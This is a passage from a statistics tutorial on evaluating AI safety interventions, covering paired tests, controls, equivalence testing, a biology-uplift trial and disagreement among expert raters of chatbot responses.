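The interval for the steering result runs from 3.8 to 16.8 percentage points. Because of the imaginary changes, it has a width above zero even when no real result changes. In Arawjo's simulations, coverage for this type of interval never fell below 90%, while coverage for the ordinary bootstrap fell to 1% in the worst case.

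Both the test and the interval assume independent hazards. If most of the 19 corrections fall in two or three of the 18 clinical categories, the p-value is too small and the interval too narrow.

### Beating the unmodified model and beating the control

The p-value of 0.003 shows that Qwen caught more hazards in the steered run than in the baseline run, but not that the truthfulness vector was the reason, since any strong steering may change some answers. Basu and colleagues also sampled the baseline answers at temperature 1.0 but had the steered model always choose its most probable next word, so the sampling method may have changed some results. Kübler and colleagues found that 1.3% to 2.8% of results changed when they reran a model or moved it to different software or hardware. Such changes tend to cancel out unless the new setting makes the model more accurate.

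A push in a random direction helps separate these explanations, because it disturbs the model equally strongly without using any information about hazards. Basu and colleagues ran this control at two strengths:

| Strength | Truthfulness vector | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 corrected, 5 lost | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
| 5 | net gain of 10 | 3 corrected, 9 lost |
| 10 | 19 corrected, 4 lost | not run |

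At strength 1, neither push had any net effect. At strength 5, the model steered with the truthfulness vector caught 75 hazards, and the randomly pushed model caught 59. McNemar's test requires the number of hazards on which the two runs differ, which Basu and colleagues don't report, but the published counts limit it. The 16-hazard advantage would be statistically significant if the runs differed on fewer than 60 hazards. The random push changed only 12 results, so for the runs to differ on 60, the truthfulness vector would have had to change at least 48, about twice as many as it changed at strength 10. The vector therefore very probably did beat this random direction at strength 5. However, this was only one random direction, and testing several would show how much their effects vary.

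There is no control result at strength 10, but suppose a random push had corrected 12 hazards and lost 5. That result would not differ significantly from the baseline (p = 0.14), while the steering result does (p = 0.003). These two p-values would not show that steering works better than a random push, because neither test compares the two directly. Steering would have caught 80 hazards and the random push 72. If they differed on 24 hazards, steering would have been right on 16 and the random push on 8, which gives p = 0.15.

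*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) calls this kind of inference very common. *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* (2025) describes a trial of a painkiller for lame cows. Pain thresholds rose significantly from baseline with the drug but not with a placebo. The abstract credited the drug, although a direct comparison found no significant difference between the groups.

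This approach can have a very high error rate. Suppose two treatments, tested in separate groups, have the same effect, and each has a probability q of differing significantly from baseline. The probability that exactly one does is 2q(1 − q), which is 9.5% when neither treatment has any effect (q = 5%) and 50% when q is 50%. *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used* (2011) gives the same two figures for clinical trials.

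A control that overrode random concepts changed the conclusion about concept steering. Steering corrected 17 of the missed physician-written hazards and lost 25 that had been caught. The control corrected 26 and lost 29, so it did slightly better overall. Basu and colleagues report p = 0.84 for the comparison and conclude that the corrections came from general disturbance. That p-value can't come from these hazards alone, though the conclusion doesn't depend on the discrepancy. Steering caught 39 of them and the control caught 44, so the p-value could be at most about 0.66, however much the two runs overlapped.

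### The cost in false alarms

A method can catch more hazards by raising more alarms overall. The truthfulness vector points from the average internal state for missed hazards to the average for caught ones, and was built without harmless messages. Steering with it could make Qwen recommend urgent care more often for all messages, including harmless ones. Basu and colleagues report 40 false alarms on the 256 harmless cases before steering, but give no false-alarm count for any steered run.

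The missing false-alarm rate could decide whether the method is useful. Suppose steering raised the alarm rate by 10 percentage points for both hazards and harmless messages. At the real messages' 6% base rate, 1,000 messages would contain 60 hazards and 940 harmless messages, so the clinic would catch 6 more hazards but receive 94 more false alarms. Paired studies of two medical tests avoid this gap by using one two-by-two table for people with the disease and another for people without it, as in *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies*. McNemar's test works the same way on the second table, where a loss is a new false alarm.

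### How many hazards a paired comparison needs

The required number of hazards depends on the difference to be detected, d, and on the discordance, q:

n = [ 1.96 × √q + 0.842 × √(q − d²) ]² / d²

This is the formula in *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, a protocol for comparing two ways of finding tooth decay, with values for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level and 80% power.

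With a discordance of 20% and a difference of 5 points, n is 626 hazards. An unpaired study of methods with sensitivities of 80% and 85% would need about 903 hazards for each method, or 1,806 in total. The table shows how the paired number varies:

| Difference to detect | Discordance 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 870 | 1,742 | 2,614 |
| 5 points | 312 | 626 | 940 |
| 10 points | 77 | 155 | 234 |

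For the same difference in sensitivity, a comparison needs more hazards when discordance is higher, because disagreements in opposite directions add noise. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for the discordance. For sensitivities of 80% and 85%, it ranges from 5%, when every disagreement favors the better method, to 29%, when the two methods' results are unrelated. The formula gives a sample size of 155 hazards at the lower limit and 909 at the upper, where pairing no longer helps.

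The discordance is hard to guess in advance. It was 16% for the truthfulness vector at strength 10 and 32% for concept steering, while the median in Singh's comparisons of compressed models was 12%. Evaluators can estimate it from a pilot study. They can also count disagreements partway through the main study and adjust its size, as long as they don't look at which method is ahead.

The study in the running example could reliably detect only a large improvement. With 144 hazards, and two methods that gave different results on 16% of them, it had 80% power to detect a difference of about 9 percentage points but only about 32% power to detect one of 5 points.

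Hazards with the same result under both methods don't affect McNemar's test, so evaluators can run both methods on a large batch of unlabeled messages and ask the experts to label only those on which the verdicts differ, without telling them which method flagged each one. At a 6% base rate, evaluators need to collect about 10,400 messages to find 626 hazards. If the methods disagree on 20% of the messages, the experts label about 2,100. The labels show which method catches more hazards and which raises more false alarms. Evaluators can't calculate either method's sensitivity from them, because nobody has counted the hazards that both methods caught or both missed.

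Kübler and colleagues used the same property to shorten a benchmark of 12,032 questions. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness and dropped the 5,604 questions that it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions included 86% to 89% of those on which two compressed versions differed from the original. A safety test could similarly concentrate on borderline hazards. The comparison would then need fewer examples, but a difference of 10 points on borderline hazards may be only 5 points on all hazards.

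### Trying many settings and reporting the best

Basu and colleagues tested 18 versions of four methods: seven of concept steering, two of sparse autoencoder steering, four of activation patching and five of truthfulness vector steering. If no version had any real effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%. The chance of at least one apparent improvement would be about 37%, because half of the false positives would be apparent harms. The real figures are lower, since neighboring strengths of the same method tend to give similar results, but still well above 5%.

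The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. The p-values before that point count as significant. The table gives the corrected p-values, capped at 1, for the most favorable reported setting of each method. For concept steering, that setting fixed each concept near the top of its range among caught hazards. It did slightly better than the setting with 17 corrections and 25 losses.

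| Method | Corrected / lost | Exact p | Multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness vector | 19 / 4 | 0.0026 | 4 | 0.010 |
| Activation patching | 16 / 5 | 0.027 | 3 | 0.080 |
| Concept steering | 19 / 24 | 0.54 | 2 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Activation patching would be significant as a single test but is not after the correction. Even this correction is too lenient, because each row is already the best of several settings. Correcting for all 18 settings means multiplying the truthfulness vector's p-value by up to 18, which gives 0.047 with the exact test, 0.028 with mid-p and 0.063 with the continuity-corrected version. The study's best result therefore remains significant under some versions of McNemar's test but not others, which is another reason to choose the version in advance.

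The Holm correction is never less powerful than the simpler Bonferroni correction, though the gain is often small. In Arawjo's simulations with pass/fail scores, the chance of showing that the best system beat all the others was 21.0% with Bonferroni and 21.9% with Holm. More complicated procedures reached 22.8%.

Basu and colleagues also computed the steering vector from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, a problem that no correction of this kind fixes. The vector is the difference between the average internal states for the 65 caught and 79 missed hazards. With so few hazards and 3,584 numbers in each state, part of that difference is peculiar to these cases, so steering along it may work better on them than on new hazards. For concept steering, when choosing concepts for each case, they left that case out, but they describe no such step for the vector.

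The result of a comparison can depend on the examples used to build the methods. Singh's experiment compared two compression methods that each need a small sample of text for calibration. In five of eight comparisons, drawing a different sample from the same source reversed which method came out ahead.

The best remedy is a held-out confirmation set. Evaluators use one set of hazards to compute the vector and choose the layer and strength, then test that single setting once, alongside its random control, on a separate set. Because this test has only one main comparison, it needs no correction for the settings tried earlier. At 16% discordance, confirming a true gain over the unmodified model takes about 124 new hazards if the gain is 10 points and about 500 if it is 5 points. Evaluators should plan for a smaller gain than they observed, because the best of many results tends to be partly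 due to luck.

If new hazards are too expensive, the evaluators can split the existing 144, but a test on half of them would have only about 57% power to detect a 10-point gain. Cross-validation is more efficient because every hazard serves as a test case. The evaluators divide the hazards into, say, five groups, compute the vector and choose the strength on four of them, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every group. If they keep each clinical category within one group, they can also see whether the method works on types of hazard it was not built from.

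Preregistration makes such choices visible to others. Before seeing the results, the researchers publish the main comparison, the setting, the statistical test, the number of hazards and the rules for excluding cases. This still leaves some room for judgment, as Singh's preregistered audit of claims about compressed models shows. The first count of claims that rested on too few test items was one of 12. A new reading of an ambiguous sentence in the plan raised the count to five, and a later ruling on one source reduced it to four, which stood in the published version for ten days. Singh then withdrew the new reading, and the final count was one of 11. Readers can follow these changes because the plan was frozen and every amendment is dated.

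## Testing the claim that a method makes no difference

With the truthfulness vector at a steering strength of 1, Qwen caught five of the hazards it had missed without the vector and missed five it had caught. McNemar's test gives p = 1 for this result. But small studies often give high p-values even when a real effect exists, so this p-value alone does not show that the vector has no effect. Showing the absence of an effect requires a different test, which a study with too little data will fail.

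### Why a non-significant result is not enough

A comparison on 144 hazards with 16% discordance has about 32% power to detect a true gain of 5 points, so about two thirds of such studies would miss the gain and find no significant difference. A nonsignificant result therefore doesn't prove that a method makes no difference, since evaluators could make that result more likely simply by labeling fewer examples.

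Basu and colleagues also gave Steerling the physician-written cases with the patient described as white, Black or Hispanic. The model caught 64 of 132 hazards for Black patients, 59 for white patients and 49 for Hispanic patients. They call the differences not significant (p = 0.24), but that p-value is for overall accuracy, which includes the harmless cases. The gap in sensitivity between Black and Hispanic patients is 11 percentage points, with a 90% interval of about 1 to 21 points if we treat the two groups as separate sets of cases. This gap is the largest of three, so chance has probably inflated it, but the data are still far from showing that the model treats the groups equally.

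The same mistake can affect decisions about releasing a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial of whether novices planning a biological weapon got more help from Reflection's Beam model than from Kimi K3, an existing model. The company wrote that because the sample was small and had a large outlier, "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift" (uplift is the extra ability a model gives its user). But those problems weaken the evidence for any conclusion, including that one. Comparing two models also can't show by itself whether either one helps.

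### Two one-sided tests

The two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the two methods differ by at least the equivalence margin m, which is the largest difference that would still count as no difference in practice. For an observed difference d with standard error SE, the steps are:

1. Choose m before seeing the data.
2. Test the hypothesis that the new method is worse by m or more. Reject it if (d + m)/SE is above 1.645.
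3. Test the hypothesis that the new method is better by m or more. Reject it if (m − d)/SE is above 1.645.
4. Conclude that the methods are equivalent only if both tests reject. The p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two.

Each test has a 5% error rate. Running two of them needs no correction, because the new method can't be both much worse and much better, so at most one of the hypotheses is true.

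Both tests reject exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval, from d − 1.645 × SE to d + 1.645 × SE, lies between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% at one end.

For the truthfulness vector at strength 1, d is zero and 10 of the 144 results changed, so the standard error is √10/144, or 2.2 points, and the 90% interval is ±3.6 points. With a margin of 5 points, both tests give 5/2.2 = 2.28 and p = 0.011, so the result meets the margin. Activation patching at strength 1, with six corrections and six losses (±4.0 points), and the push in a random direction, with seven of each (±4.3 points), also meet it.

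These intervals assume independent hazards. If corrections and losses cluster by clinical category, a design effect above about 1.9 would widen the truthfulness vector's interval past 5 points. The 5-point margin is an illustration, since Basu and colleagues did not set one.

Methods with equivalent sensitivity can still behave differently. Ten patients would have received a different verdict, and a clinic would care if the newly missed cases were cardiac emergencies and the newly caught ones were prescription problems. In Singh's 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, 145 compressed models had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but 128 of those 145 got a different set of questions right.

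A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether safety scores change when developers put a model inside a scaffold, which is software that organizes its work into steps. One scaffold, ReAct, had a significant effect overall (p = 0.017), but the effect was smaller than the 2-point margin. A method can also be equivalent overall without being equivalent on every benchmark. ReAct showed equivalence on three of four benchmarks, and only 4 of the 12 comparisons across all three scaffolds did.

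An inconclusive result may be the most common outcome. With a margin of 2 points, Singh found equivalence in 121 of the 1,707 comparisons and a significant difference in 390, with 11 counted in both groups. The other 1,207, or 71%, had too little data to support either conclusion.

### Claims that safety is no worse

A developer who makes a model cheaper to run usually wants to show only that the new version catches no fewer hazards. This requires a non-inferiority test, which keeps only step 2 of TOST. The new version passes if the lower end of the 90% interval is above −m.

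At strength 10, the truthfulness vector raised Qwen's sensitivity by 10.4 points (90% interval 5.1 to 15.7). With a 5-point margin, the steered model is non-inferior to the unsteered one but not equivalent to it.

A claim that safety is no worse also needs a test on harmless examples, with its own margin for false alarms. Basu and colleagues' data include no false-alarm counts for the steered runs, so the data can't support this broader claim even at strength 10.

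Non-inferiority tests can also allow a gradual decline. If each new version only has to be less than 5 points worse than the previous one, performance could fall by almost 20 points over four updates without failing a test. Comparing every version with a fixed reference avoids this.

### Choosing the margin

The choice of margin can decide the result of an equivalence test. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared five language-model designs in pairs on loss, a measure of prediction error. Five of the ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. The study also included a design known to differ, to check that the measurement could detect a difference. Its 90% interval, −0.041 to −0.025, does not fit inside either margin, so it correctly fails the equivalence test at both. But even this design would count as equivalent at the "generous"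 margin of 0.05 that the study also reports.

Researchers justify margins in several ways:

- *Safety Under Scaffolding* used 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.
- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points to compare the top group of models, because the gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 points.
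- *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point quality scale. This was about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the typical disagreement between annotators.

In safety evaluations, the best way to justify an equivalence margin is by its effect on decisions and on people. A difference can be small compared with the gap between groups of models or the disagreement between annotators and still cause harm. At a 6% base rate, a loss of 5 percentage points in sensitivity means three more missed hazards in every 1,000 messages. A clinic might accept that if the hazards were late prescription refills, but not if they were heart attacks.

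How much a given margin matters also depends on the starting rate. A 2-point drop from 98% sensitivity doubles the number of missed hazards, while a 2-point drop from 70% raises it by 7%. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports equivalence separately for each benchmark for this reason. When a new safeguard replaces an old one, the margin must be smaller than the old safeguard's benefit. If the old safeguard is a filter that adds 10 points of sensitivity, a replacement that adds almost none could pass a test with a 10-point margin.

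Evaluators have to choose the margin before they see the data, because every interval fits inside some margin. Someone who has already seen an interval of ±3.6 points can find a reason to choose a margin of 4 points instead of 3. Published claims rarely meet this standard. None of the 16 equivalence claims that Singh audited stated a margin in advance. Reporting the result for a few other margins is also useful, as long as the evaluators name the main one before seeing the data.

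### Reporting the smallest effect ruled out

Evaluators who did not set a margin can report the smallest effect that their data rule out, which readers can compare with their own margin. This effect is the size of the end of the 90% interval farther from zero, or |d| + 1.645 × SE. For the truthfulness vector at strength 1, it is 3.6 points.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, call such figures "exclusion bounds" and distinguish them from equivalence at a margin set in advance. They studied what happens when a new version of a language model takes over scoring research proposals. Giving the old and new versions the same facts about each proposal changed the gap between their scores by 0.06 standard deviations, and the data rule out a change of 0.143 or more. In a separate experiment with 33 proposals, the estimated effect was also near zero (−0.08), but the bound was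 0.43. In their appendix, they describe a result with such a wide bound as inconclusive, although they call this one a null in the main text.

Bayesian methods can also support a claim of no effect. If a Bayesian interval lies inside the margin, the difference is probably small, given the prior. A Bayes factor instead compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It divides the probability of the data if there is no effect by the average probability of the data across possible effect sizes, weighted by a prior.

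With five corrections and five losses, the Bayes factor depends heavily on the prior. If the vector has no net effect, the probability of an even split among the ten changes is 24.6%. If the prior under the alternative hypothesis makes every true share of corrections from 0% to 100% equally likely, that probability is 9.1%, and the Bayes factor is 2.7 in favor of no effect. If the prior is instead concentrated on modest effects, with a 95% chance that the true share is between 29% and 71%, the probability is 20.0% and the Bayes factor is only 1.2. The wide prior gives more support to no effect because it puts more weight on large effects, which make an even split unlikely. Evaluators should therefore state their prior and show how the result changes under other reasonable priors.

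### How many hazards an equivalence test needs

For paired comparisons, Singh gives this formula for the number of examples:

n = ( (z_α + z_β) × √p_d / m )²

Here p_d is the discordance, z_α is 1.645 for a 5% error rate in each test, and z_β is 0.842. With 20% discordance and no true difference, a 5-point margin requires (2.487 × 0.447 / 0.05)², or about 495, hazards, and a 10-point margin requires 124.

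These numbers give 80% power for a non-inferiority test but only about 60% for an equivalence test (TOST), not the 80% Singh states. When the true difference is zero, each of the two one-sided tests has a 20% chance of failing, and equivalence requires both to succeed. For 80% power, each can fail only 10% of the time, which means using 1.282 for z_β. This raises the requirement to 686 hazards for a 5-point margin and 172 for a 10-point margin. At a 6% base rate, finding 686 hazards means labeling about 11,400 messages.

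Singh also says that detecting a difference takes more examples than certifying equivalence at the same margin. With the corrected figure, detecting a difference takes fewer examples than certifying equivalence. At 20% discordance, detecting a 5-point difference takes 626 hazards.

The formula assumes that the true difference is zero, so Singh calls its results minimums. If the new method is really 2 points worse, it is only 3 points from the edge of a 5-point margin, and showing equivalence takes about 1,370 hazards.

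The number of examples needed depends on how often the two methods disagree, not on how hard the task is. For compressed models, Singh's tables list 2,164 questions as the number needed for a 2-point margin on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but only 749 on GPQA, a harder science test. The compressed and original models typically differed on 14% of MMLU questions and 4.8% of GPQA questions.

With 144 hazards, the study in the running example was too small to show equivalence reliably. The truthfulness vector at strength 1 had 7% discordance, and at that rate the study had only a 47% chance of meeting a 5-point margin even if the vector had no net effect. At 20% discordance, the smallest margin the study could have met with 80% power is about 11 points.

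### Hazard concepts against random concepts

Basu and colleagues describe concept steering as "indistinguishable from random perturbation". Of the 85 physician-written hazards that Steerling had missed, steering with hazard-related concepts corrected 17 (20%) and steering with random concepts corrected 26 (31%). If we treat the two sets of results as separate groups, the 90% interval for the difference runs from 21 percentage points fewer corrections with hazard-related concepts to about zero. These results do not establish that the two methods are equivalent within a margin of 5 percentage points, or even 20.

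Both methods ran on the same hazards, so a paired interval would be more accurate, but it requires the number of hazards that both corrected, which Basu and colleagues don't report. Whatever the overlap, the interval extends to a deficit of at least 16 points for the hazard concepts. Counting all the hazards each method caught, including the ones it didn't lose, gives 39 against 44 of 132. The narrowest possible 90% interval for that difference is −8 to +1 points, which also fails a 5-point margin.

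The reported p-value of 0.84 is too high for the corrections and the losses, as it is for the hazards caught. McNemar's test gives at most 0.22 for corrections and 0.64 for losses. Including harmless cases could give 0.84, but that would test a different claim. Basu and colleagues don't say which table they used.

The experiment tested whether steering with hazard-related concepts works better than steering with random ones. The data exclude an advantage of more than about 2 points in corrections, regardless of how the results overlapped. For all hazards caught, the upper limit on the advantage is between 1 and 8 points, depending on the overlap. The study therefore supports the one-sided claim that choosing hazard-related concepts gave little or no benefit over random ones, but not the claim that the two kinds of steering have the same effect.

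### When nothing changes at all

Sparse autoencoder steering changed no verdict on any of the 144 hazards, even at double strength. The 90% Bonett–Price interval is only ±1.6 points, so judged by the interval alone, this is the study's strongest null result.

But the control, which fixed random features instead of hazard-related ones, also changed no verdicts. That is surprising, since a random push of strength 1 changed 14 verdicts in a different experiment on the same model. The method also replaces the model's internal state at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and one might expect reconstruction errors alone to change a few verdicts.

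Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers of the model compensated for the change. Their data are equally consistent with a change that was too weak to matter, or with a programming error that kept it from reaching the model. In either of the last two cases, the experiment provides little evidence about whether hazard features can correct errors.

A positive control, which is a change that should produce a visible effect, would help to separate these explanations if tested with the same code, examples and scoring. The researchers could have increased the strength until the replies changed, or fixed the value of a feature with an obvious effect, such as the language of the reply. If even an extreme setting left every reply identical word for word, the likely cause would be an error in the code. The random control can't serve as a positive control because nobody knows in advance that it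 should change anything.

A positive control also tests the scoring. The keyword parser in this study missed many replies that recommended contacting the patient's provider. If steering had changed a reply from reassurance to that advice, the parser could have recorded no change. Such insensitive scoring favors a claim of equivalence because it makes two methods look more alike than they are.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) supports a null result much more thoroughly. The study altered the internal states of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed, and their answers were no better than chance. In 11,216 paired trials on two of the models, the answers scored 50.07% at distinguishing altered from unaltered runs, where guessing would score 50%. The data rule out an advantage over guessing of more than 0.11 percentage points.

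Ferrara then used a simple classifier to read the internal states of those two models. It could tell whether a run had been altered with 95.8% accuracy for one model and 75.0% for the other, so there was something to report. As a positive control, Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B to report such changes and tested it on 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs, using alterations that were not in its training. The trained copy answered correctly on all 200 runs.

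The positive control shows that the test can detect a strong signal, but a model with a weak ability to report changes would better show whether the test can detect effects near the bound. The bound also accounts only for sampling error. Ferrara found that counting unreadable answers as "no change detected", instead of dropping them, moved the main estimate by 32 times its own size and reversed its sign.

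### A null result with policy weight: the Active Site trial

AI developers and governments worry that language models could help untrained people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this concern in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to the internet alone or to the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

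The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. A one-sided test for an advantage from the models gave P = 0.759.

This result rules out a large benefit in percentage points. A 90% confidence interval built from the Wilson limits of the two groups runs from 8 points lower to 5 points higher with language models. It excludes both the 21.6-point gain (from 18.8% to 40.4%) that Hong and colleagues had planned the trial to detect and the 15-point gain (from 12% to 27%) that a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted.

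The result is much less informative as a ratio. The completion rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the rate. The researchers calculated that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling, because so few people in either group succeeded. If 6.6% of novices succeed without the models and the models have no effect, excluding a doubling of that rate with 80% power would take roughly 370 people per group.

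Whether this result counts as "no difference" depends on the margin, and the trial did not set one because it was designed to detect a benefit. The result would meet a margin of 10 points but not a margin set at a doubling. A 10-point margin would be hard to defend for a skill that could contribute to a mass-casualty attack.

Other outcomes suggested a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks after seeing the results. They estimated that language models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, they estimated a factor of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate changes direction because the Bayesian model uses information from the tasks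 where more people succeeded, which depends on the reasonable assumption that effects on different tasks are related.

Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" the share of novices who completed complex laboratory work, although they saw signs of a small benefit. They called the trial underpowered and warned against using it to estimate the worst case. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, was more cautious in its summary, writing that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect" and that measuring the effect precisely would require a larger sample. The intervals support this wording better than they support "did not substantially increase", which is hard to assess without a margin that defines a substantial increase.

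One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that the result had led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The author gave 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. The Active Site data exclude a gain that large for the models and participants tested. But the author also argued that trials can't be the only basis for judging risk, because participants may not learn to get the most out of a model. In this trial, 40% of participants with access to language models never uploaded an image for help.

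The trial also had no positive control, such as a third group with an expert tutor. Without one, the low completion rates could mean that the models were unhelpful or that almost nobody could finish in eight weeks, whatever help they had. The cell culture results suggest that the trial could detect help on easier tasks.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the participants' conversations by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found that the models often gave wrong advice. Hands-on skill was therefore not the only barrier, although the result is commonly explained by saying that laboratory work depends on skill that text can't teach. Better models could remove some of the other barriers. In the paper's comparison, a 2026 model gave correct advice where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong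 materials and method. Even a much larger trial of the mid-2025 models could not have ruled out a benefit from later models.

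## When expert labelers disagree

Basu and colleagues measured Qwen's sensitivity as 45%, using labels that three physicians had settled by consensus. Three other physicians might have labeled different cases as hazards, which would have changed the figure with the same answers from Qwen. Comparing the experts' labels before they confer gives some idea of how large this problem is. The right response to a disagreement depends on whether one expert is wrong or the experts hold different but defensible standards.

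### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of examples on which two experts give the same label. It can mislead when hazards are rare, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time even if they never pick the same hazard. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the experts would agree if each applied the hazard label at their actual rate, but to randomly chosen examples. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

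Suppose two physicians each recognize 90% of hazards and 95% of harmless messages, and their mistakes are unrelated. The table shows their expected labels for 4,000 messages.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both say hazard | 1,625 | 333 |
| Only the first says hazard | 275 | 207 |
| Only the second says hazard | 275 | 207 |
| Both say harmless | 1,825 | 3,253 |
| Observed agreement | 86% | 90% |
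| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.56 |

At the 10% base rate, each physician calls 540 messages hazards, or 13.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.135² + 0.865², or 76.6%, and kappa is (0.897 − 0.766)/(1 − 0.766) = 0.56. At a base rate of 1%, the physicians would still agree on 90% of messages, but kappa would be only 0.13.

Kappa falls even though the physicians are equally skilled in every case, so kappas from test sets with different base rates are not comparable. The fall still reflects a real problem, because a larger share of flags are false alarms at the lower base rate. When the first physician flags a message, the second agrees 86% of the time at the higher base rate (1,625 of 1,900) and 62% at the lower one (333 of 540).

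Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on ordered scales it gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. By Krippendorff's convention, data with an alpha below 0.667 are too unreliable to support conclusions. For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the rated items rather than from noise or differences between raters. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is excellent. Like kappa, the ICC tends to be low when the items hardly differ.

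### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses to invented mental-health messages. Four language models had written 90 responses each. After a 90-minute training session with practice ratings, the psychiatrists independently scored each response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

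| Factor | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

The ICCs for a single psychiatrist's ratings are all in the poor range. The average of all three psychiatrists' ratings is more reliable, but its ICCs still range only from 0.22 to 0.56.

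An alpha of −0.203 means the psychiatrists disagreed more than chance would predict. They used different parts of the scale, with Expert C giving a 2 to 92% of the responses while Expert A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. Three raters who always gave 2, 3 and 4 respectively would have an alpha of about −0.5, because two ratings of the same response would always differ, while two ratings drawn at random would sometimes come from the same rater and match. Jafari and colleagues explain the negative alpha differently, saying that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low. However, the ICC for the same factor is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists did not rank the responses in opposite orders.

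The psychiatrists also disagreed more on some subjects than on others. The mean absolute deviation, a measure of the spread between raters in scale points, was 0.60 for responses that risked supporting suicidal thinking, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although their table shows slightly more disagreement over responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD has a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.26 points. These two categories come from near the top and bottom of a list of ten, and comparing such categories tends to exaggerate the gap.

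The low ICCs for harm don't necessarily mean that psychiatrists would disagree about a dangerous response. Expert C's average scores for severity and likelihood of harm were 4.73 and 4.78 on a scale where 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C saw little danger in most responses. When few responses are dangerous, harm scores vary little between responses, and the ICC can be low even if raters mostly agree. Of the three experts, C rated the responses least harmful but also least adequate as support. Jafari and colleagues say that C perceived the most harm, which contradicts their own rubric.

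In interviews after the ratings, each psychiatrist described a different priority. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help and considered a safe but cold answer a failure. Expert C stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong for another. On boundaries, C gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

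Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies that more training or discussion could not reconcile. The interviews support this for the broad priorities, but the boundaries factor is weaker evidence than it looks. The rubric's level 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care. Level 2 describes a response with no disclaimer that oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A response that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither level, so the psychiatrists had to decide which part mattered more. Two separate yes-or-no questions might have removed much of the disagreement. Each psychiatrist also rated each response only once, so the study could not measure how consistent each psychiatrist's own ratings were.

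### Checking whether a result depends on one expert

Disagreement between experts doesn't always change an evaluation's conclusion. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) tested software that searches image collections for errors. Three dermatologists judged whether the diagnosis attached to each of 400 skin photographs was clearly wrong, and their alpha was only 0.42. The same three had an alpha of 0.91 when they judged whether two photographs were near duplicates, so their low agreement on diagnoses was due more to the difficulty of the question than to carelessness.

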